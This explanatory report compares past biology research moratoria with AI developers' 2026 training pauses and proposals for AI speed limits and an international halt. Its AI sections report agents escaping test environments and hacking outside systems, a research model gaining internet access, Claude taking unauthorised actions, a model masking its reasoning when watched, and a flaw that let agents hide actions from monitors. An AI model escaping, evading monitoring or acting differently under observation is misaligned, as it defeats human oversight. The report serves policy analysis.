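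The government set no end date for the pause. It planned to weigh the benefits and risks of the research and then adopt a policy, a process that took three years and two months. On 19 December 2017 the health department issued a framework for deciding which projects to fund, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* welcomed the framework, but some said it left important questions open, such as how to publish risky results responsibly.

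The framework required a panel to review proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, but funding agencies decided which proposals to send. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the preparedness office (ASPR) of the health department (HHS), lists only four proposals. Two of them, from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, had passed scientific review in 2013 and then fallen under the funding pause, so their teams had spent the money on other work. The government approved both, but according to HHS, the funding agency did not refer them to the panel until 2018.

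### The suspension of 2025 and the ban of 2026

The Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute, because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research until a new policy was ready. Agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

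The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) turned the suspension into a permanent ban on federal funding. The ban covers any research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. If a project might fit this definition, an agency can fund it once an independent body has confirmed that it does not.

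NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects suspended until that body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance. The deadlines fell in October and November 2026, about a year and a half after the suspension began.

According to the article on Huxiu, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy might prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. The penalties make her fear plausible, since some scientists may avoid the subject altogether. Those who fail to recognise and report that their work has become dangerous can lose federal funding for up to five years, whereas declaring a harmless project delays it only for the months a review takes.

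### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune systems might fail to detect it, because they recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it.

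On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread uncontrollably. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes the 299-page technical report behind the warning. The scientists asked that nobody create mirror organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, to continue, according to UNIAN's *«Дзеркальні бактерії» можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*.

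The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists knew of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria, so no project had to stop. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. The scientists estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* treats that decade as a chance to set safeguards before the hazard exists.

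The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, according to ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary promises first, and regulation later. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published guidance that supports research on mirror molecules but not on organisms that can reproduce (ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026)). The US policy of July 2026 bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, although only in a footnote. No government had passed a law against creating them by September, according to an article on Huxiu.

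Some experts doubt that the danger is so great. British government science advisers point out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also hinder it from infecting normal cells (KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026)). Researchers would have to create such a bacterium to test this in a whole organism.

It is also unclear how much time the call has gained, since nobody was close to making mirror life. The work it permits may even be shortening the decade of lead time. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to create mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several mirror parts, including enzymes (BBC Science Focus). Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. If both lines of work succeed, anyone who later ignored the call would have much less left to do, even if everyone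 had complied until then.

### Why some pauses produced rules and others argument

Researchers seem to have kept to the pauses of 1974 and 2012, probably in part because few people could do the experiments and most of them knew one another. But the 2012 pause, on influenza research, settled far less than the 1974 one. Many of the influenza researchers' critics were epidemiologists and biosafety experts, who had no experiments to suspend and no say in when the pause ended.

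The question each group had to answer better explains why compromise was easier at Asilomar than in the later disputes. Most participants at Asilomar assumed the research was worth doing and discussed how to do it safely. The organisers left deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. That left a technical problem on which participants could compromise, because a doubtful experiment could go ahead in a more secure laboratory. In 2012 and 2014 the dispute was over whether some experiments were worth doing at all. Better laboratories reduce the risk of an accident, but they don't resolve disagreements about how useful the results are or how much risk is acceptable.

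The Asilomar meeting also had a rough date from the start. The 60-day pause had a deadline but no meeting with the authority to decide anything, and it lasted six times as long as planned. A scheduled meeting is not enough, since scientists have discussed mirror life at conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore without producing a binding rule. Asilomar's recommendations, by contrast, went to an NIH committee that was waiting to turn them into guidelines.

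NIH could enforce those guidelines because it could withhold grants. Control over funding largely explains why rules are binding, but it does not make people accept them. The US government could also withhold funding in 2014 and 2026, yet scientists have disputed the resulting rules from both sides.

The nearness of a hazard has both helped and hindered moratoria. In 1974, geneticists could already do the experiments and were eager to continue, which gave them a reason to agree on rules quickly. The influenza pause began only after researchers had created the altered viruses. Mirror bacteria are still far off, so scientists and funders give up very little by promising not to make them, but governments may also feel less need to pass laws.

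There are too few cases to separate the explanations. The one that fits best is that a pause leads to accepted rules if most of those involved already agree on whether the work should go ahead and a funder is ready to enforce the conditions. The hazard in genetics also turned out to be smaller than geneticists had feared, so NIH could loosen the rules with little risk. Gain-of-function researchers have not been able to show the same about their work, because a long period without an accident is weak evidence that a rare disaster is unlikely.

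### Lost research, self-interest and other funders

Scientists who do the research say that pausing it is dangerous. Kawaoka argued in 2013 that his experiments would improve vaccines and bird flu surveillance, and that "the greater risk is not doing research", according to Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that the new ban could leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks.

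In *Headwinds and harm*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Wain-Hobson replies that research on natural viruses is essential but remains possible. He challenges his opponents to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from making a virus more dangerous. This is a fair challenge to the claim about vaccines, but it does not address surveillance. Laboratories that track bird flu look for the mutations the ferret experiments identified, although a virus without them could still become transmissible another way. The tuberculosis projects are a better example of lost research. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so the case for suspending work on it is weaker.

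Another criticism is that scientists should not decide for themselves when their own work is safe enough. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the halt. Its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the July letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided that the NIH guidelines were not enough and stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. The influenza researchers also decided for themselves that their pause had served its purpose.

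Defenders of self-regulation reply that only specialists could have noticed these hazards early, and that they made some personal sacrifices to warn about them. Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria gave up a goal of their own, and Berg faced years of public controversy for speaking out. Distillations quotes him as saying in 1977 that the halt had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would call for it again.

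A funding pause also does not restrict people who have other sources of money. The 2014 pause did not apply to private or foreign funders, and neither does the 2026 ban, though universities that receive federal money for life sciences must report any such research they do with other funds. The White House wants to explore rules for privately funded work, but a complete ban would need a new law. Until then, the government can threaten a private laboratory only with the loss of future federal grants and contracts, which matters little if the laboratory does not want them. Other countries can also continue the work.

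## Pauses and delays at AI companies in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers for a halt like the one geneticists had accepted in 1974. Developers would pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the most capable model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for six months. The letter also called for more safety research and for regulation. Although more than 30,000 people signed it, including prominent researchers and executives, according to Longterm Wiki, no developer stopped.

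If developers had stopped, the value of the six months would have depended on how they used them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made the same point when he called for a slowdown in September 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry "must make wise use of the time we gain". By then OpenAI and Anthropic had each interrupted some of their own work and could describe how they had used the time.

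### What stopped and what carried on

The table lists the six interruptions that the two companies made between July and December. Most were responses to AI agents escaping from test environments and breaking into other organisations' computers. Several of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Models often use software tools and computer networks at this stage, so they can do damage before release.

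| Company and date | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Work done | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Some reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude in tests | New safeguards against escape | Other training and research |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | An attack by its agents in July, and the hacking ability of its next model | Isolation of research systems, wider monitoring | Smaller training runs and tests |
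| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained internet access | Simulated attacks on its own defences, repairs | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour | Not disclosed | Sale of earlier models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | More secure computing clusters, staff moved to safety | Small-scale research |
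| Anthropic, 30 November (announced) | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Risk of misuse | Work on safeguards | Sale of existing models |

OpenAI explained its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it concluded that Astra, its next model, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's risk scale. It cut off riskier research from the internet and other internal networks. It also installed detectors that examine a model's internal activity and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. Many Astra jobs stayed on hold until engineers moved them to the more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according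 to its post *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

Anthropic announced a similar summer pause in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, saying it had halted outside cyber tests and some higher-risk reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape or exploit its test environment and alerts a human. By 1 September, Anthropic had resumed most of the work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

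During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services, and some reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October after repairing the weaknesses.

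The GPT-6.1 Astra decision stopped a release, but not necessarily any research. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model. Withholding the model reduces the harm that customers could do with it, or that it could do while working for them, but does not prevent OpenAI from using it to develop the next one.

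### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Amodei announced the longest training delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers, which a thief could use to run the model) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and promised to extend the delay if the improvements were inadequate in January.

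Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists the work under way. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though not necessarily during the delay. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reported on 3 December that customers kept access to the current models.

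Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. If the company has cleared the model for internal use, staff may use it for safety and security work during that time. The wait gives them time to study the model before using it to help build its successor. Amodei calls it a first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, and he wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

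The wait delays research only slightly at first, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, a 14-day wait sets the work back by 2.3 days. The delay is seven days if the model would double the speed of research, and nearly 13 if it would make research ten times faster. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI does most of the research, which is the situation it is meant for. It also sets a minimum interval between generations of models, however quickly a future system could train its successor.

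### How much delay remained

The gross delay of Anthropic's next model is at least six weeks, but the net delay could be shorter. Researchers can still test ideas in small runs and improve the data for the large one, so the model may be more capable when it arrives. For example, if this work preserved half of the progress Anthropic would normally have made, a six-week gross delay would become a net delay of three weeks. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to calculate the true share. Moving staff to safety projects slows capability research further, and could continue to do so after January.

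OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. The August pause applied only to the latest models meant for release, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued, so the pauses alone probably set the company back by less than 25 days. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after it announced the first pause.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, so a fixed number of chips can do about a sixth less of that work. If all of OpenAI's research depended on running monitored models, six months would yield about five months of progress. The actual loss is smaller, because monitoring does not cover everything the company does and adding chips can make up for some of the slowdown.

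These delays are also small compared with how much AI research has sped up. METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At twice the speed, a year's progress at the earlier pace takes 26 weeks. A six-week delay raises that to 32 weeks, still far less than 52.

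Leakage reduces the net delay further, because rivals did not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding ability. Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's delay may therefore postpone its next model by several weeks but postpone equally capable AI by much less, perhaps not at all. Even so, if Anthropic uses the delay to improve its security, its model will be harder to steal.

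### What the companies gave up

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its September pause had also hurt its competitive position. Amodei called the setbacks to model launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in September that the shift to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

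None of these statements gives a figure for lost sales or customers, and a company that wants credit for restraint has a reason to stress what it gave up. But the pauses did use resources, such as staff time for security work and computing power for monitoring, that would otherwise have gone into more capable models.

Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's announcement. The company's shares, listed only on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the essay. This is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because large daily changes were not unusual. Anthropic's value had already fallen from about $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion. The essay also contained good news for shareholders. Amodei said that Claude was speeding up the development of Anthropic's own replacements for outside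 software. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, which suggests that investors noticed this passage as well as the delay.

### Whether outsiders can check a voluntary pause

Nobody outside Anthropic can compare the January start with the original schedule. In a reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining one set of models. If so, it would use its chips for the later stages of training anyway, and could call a normal gap between large runs a pause. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public false claim. A third thought Anthropic would lose too much trust for too little gain.

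These replies make a complete invention unlikely. They are weaker evidence against exaggeration, since a company could intend to start in November, fall behind for ordinary reasons and later describe all of the lost time as a safety measure. Companies often delay models for reasons other than safety. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. That August the Financial Times reported that failed training runs on Huawei chips had delayed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

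OpenAI's September pause is the clearest safety delay of 2026. It followed a known incident, had a start and an end date, and led to repairs that other software makers could confirm, including one to Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. Anthropic's delay has a plausible safety purpose and a detailed list of work, but the only evidence that the run would otherwise have started in November is Amodei's statement.

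Evaluators inside the company could supply better evidence. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised this access, and Amodei says the evaluators have begun work. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace shows that outsiders with such access can learn things the public cannot. To verify a delay, they would need a training plan dated before the company announced the delay, and records of what its chips did instead. Chips that stop pretraining one model can start other work at once, unlike North Korea's reactor in the 1990s, which inspectors could see was idle.

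Evaluators with access to a company's systems may still not check everything. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs when they reported on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

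The companies also decide for themselves when they are ready, as the influenza researchers did in 2013. Early in 2026 Anthropic loosened its promise to pause. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was high, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Amodei says a public authority should have the power to block training, but without one, Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its improvements are good enough. OpenAI also points out that it cannot know what standards other developers apply.

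### Too short or pointless

Some critics think the companies should slow down far more. Amodei says that developers can make the risks of AI very small by building it carefully. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He calls even Anthropic's standard of caution "woefully inadequate" and thinks its effort to stay in the lead pushes others to race. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but says it also gives Anthropic more influence over how carefully its rivals work.

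Six weeks is a reasonable length for some of Anthropic's tasks. Engineers can repair known flaws and move sensitive work to safer computers in that time, and OpenAI's agents found and helped close several escape routes in 11 days. Alignment is different because researchers do not yet know how to ensure that a much more capable system will behave as intended. If solving that problem requires years of research, a six-week delay contributes almost nothing to the solution, though the delay may still prevent a theft or an escape.

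Others doubt that a company achieves anything by slowing down on its own. When Anthropic loosened its promise, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He changed his mind about speed because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

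A company can consistently delay for a short time and still refuse to stop. One LessWrong commenter imagines a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI itself, and 60 per cent if a rival does. If it dropped out, the chance of a bad outcome would double from 20 to 40 per cent. A delay short enough to keep its place avoids that increase and may improve its own odds. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies acknowledge that delaying hurts their competitive position, so neither is likely to wait much longer than it thinks its position allows. The commenter's reasoning holds only if the company really is safer than its rivals, which every developer can believe about itself.

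## Proposals for a legally required or international AI slowdown

A company that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. OpenAI, Anthropic and some of their critics have therefore proposed limits for every leading developer, ranging from requiring safeguards before models pass a certain level of capability to stopping work on superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades.

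Most of the milder proposals aim to "pace" AI, which means slowing it without stopping it. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei later used the same phrase for his essays. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes most signatories as people who want better chatbots, medicine and science but do not want superintelligence in 2027. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour. Another commentator in the same post admits having no idea how to set or measure such a speed limit. OpenAI and Amodei each suggested an answer in November.

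### Safeguards before a threshold

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and not exceed it until they can better understand and monitor AI. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended this proposal in a company statement, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under their version, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of thresholds.

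OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour, because stronger models have become harder to monitor. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra although the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe.

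A rule that bars models from passing a capability threshold without safeguards causes no delay if the safeguards are ready before any model reaches the threshold. If models would reach it in six months and the safeguards take 15 months, the delay is nine months. If nobody can build the safeguards, the delay never ends. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a different rule, an annual cap on capability growth, which would slow progress even if the safeguards were ready.

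Pachocki would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower perplexity score means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that, in tests on OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token. Pachocki expects further "transformative" capabilities at around 50 per cent, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that he does not know what they would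 be and is not proposing that level as the limit.

Perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Developers also test on different data, so their scores are not comparable. Pachocki acknowledges these weaknesses and wants to combine several measures. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is a better basis for a limit than computing power, since developers have been getting more out of the same amount of computing.

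The larger gap is in enforcement. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down together, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for safety work. Altman said in September that companies could begin without an exemption or a new law, though he welcomed federal rules (The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*).

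According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law under which a qualified agency would set thresholds and block the training or use of any model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but has not suggested values for the thresholds, so nobody can estimate how much time they would gain.

### A waiting period between generations

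Amodei's other speed limit is a legally required version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing. It would last 60 to 90 days, with the same exception for safety work, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

If a new generation of models arrives every six months, adding a two-month wait during which all progress stops makes the interval eight months and slows the pace by 25 per cent (1 − 6/8). A three-month wait makes the interval nine months and slows the pace by 33 per cent.

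These figures are upper limits because, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait, researchers would keep using the previous model and lose only the extra speed of the new one:

time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/speed-up)

| Effect of the new model on research | Lost in a 60-day wait | Fall in pace | Lost in a 90-day wait | Fall in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent faster | 10 days | 5% | 15 days | 8% |
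| Twice as fast | 30 days | 14% | 45 days | 20% |
| Ten times as fast | 54 days | 23% | 81 days | 31% |
| No progress without it | 60 days | 25% | 90 days | 33% |

The loss could be even smaller if companies found ways around the rule. For example, if the rule covers only models that are much more capable than the last, a company could improve its models in steps too small to trigger it.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. If each of six AI generations had been delayed by the full wait, the delays would have been 360 and 84 days.

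A 60-day wait would slow progress more if generations became shorter. If AI could produce a successor every 30 days, the wait could cut the pace by up to two-thirds. Amodei has this runaway case in mind when he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

### A worldwide halt

A much stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, first published in 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence.

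The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is low enough to prevent anyone from training some existing models again, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

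To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for existing AI chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The proposal would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

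At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking, so fewer inspections would be needed.

The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, since these can make AI more capable without more chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods. This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a few people can work out a better method in private and test it on a small number of chips, whereas a large training run needs a building full of them.

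Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. The halt might end once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

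### AI breakout time

The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep Iran far enough from a bomb that other governments could detect a violation and respond. A halt on AI has the same requirement. AI breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from what the rules permit to a dangerous system, must exceed the time others need to notice and stop the work.

The limit on unmonitored chips provides some of this time. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that rate, 16 of them would need two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If this continued, the same 16 chips could match the result in eight months after one year, and in less than three months after two. Governments would have to lower the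 limits every year, and might eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 at once, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Another jump that large could make existing limits unsafe with little warning.

A government that openly left the treaty would be a greater danger because it could take over a monitored data centre. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would require, but if it took 10²⁷ operations, a centre with 100,000 H100s could do them in about four months, or in less than six weeks after a year of better algorithms. Inspectors would probably notice the takeover immediately, so other governments would have nearly all of that time to respond, but that is little time to organise sanctions. Scher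 and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of current AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on strict enforcement.

The models that remain in use also shorten breakout time, much as Iran's stock of enriched uranium did. Unlike uranium, a stronger model can also speed up research on its successor. Rules could therefore prohibit a model that is harmless in itself but would bring a violator too close to a dangerous one.

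### What advocates would do with the time

Amodei claims that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. NDTV Profit lists four priorities he has named for companies: fixing weaknesses in how they run and monitor models, training models to behave more reliably, studying what happens inside them, and developing tests that models cannot easily evade.

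He expects progress now because today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, which lets researchers study these problems directly. But he doesn't estimate how fast the research would reduce the risk. In Li Gan's model, whether two years would be enough depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. His claim is better supported for monitoring and security, since OpenAI and Anthropic found and fixed many flaws within weeks.

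In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. This is partly compatible with Amodei's claim, because halving a 20 per cent risk would be a large reduction but still leave 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues also accept that five years might lower the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

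If Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait gains about four months, it would fall short of even the year Amodei hopes for. His thresholds would have to provide the rest.

### Arguments against

Amodei objects to a full halt partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a halt of decades would postpone those cures.

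Another objection is that researchers may learn little from a pause that comes before the dangerous systems exist. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when studying the risks of AI was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that once one exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. Amodei's argument is also weaker against a halt today, because he now calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" for research.

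If AI never sped up its own development much, a speed limit would be unnecessary, but it would also have little downside, as the first row of the table shows. A worldwide halt would have large downsides whether or not that speedup happened.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the race cannot slow down and describes what Anthropic wants as extremely complex arms control. Anthropic says that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to take part, and it has pointed to treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the company genuinely wanted to slow down.

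Others, such as Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fear the regulator. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thinks that the largest companies would write the rules and use them to keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies. Under a framework that Anthropic published in June, the rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). This protects a start-up while it is small, but if it grew into a serious competitor, it would face rules that its rivals had helped to design.

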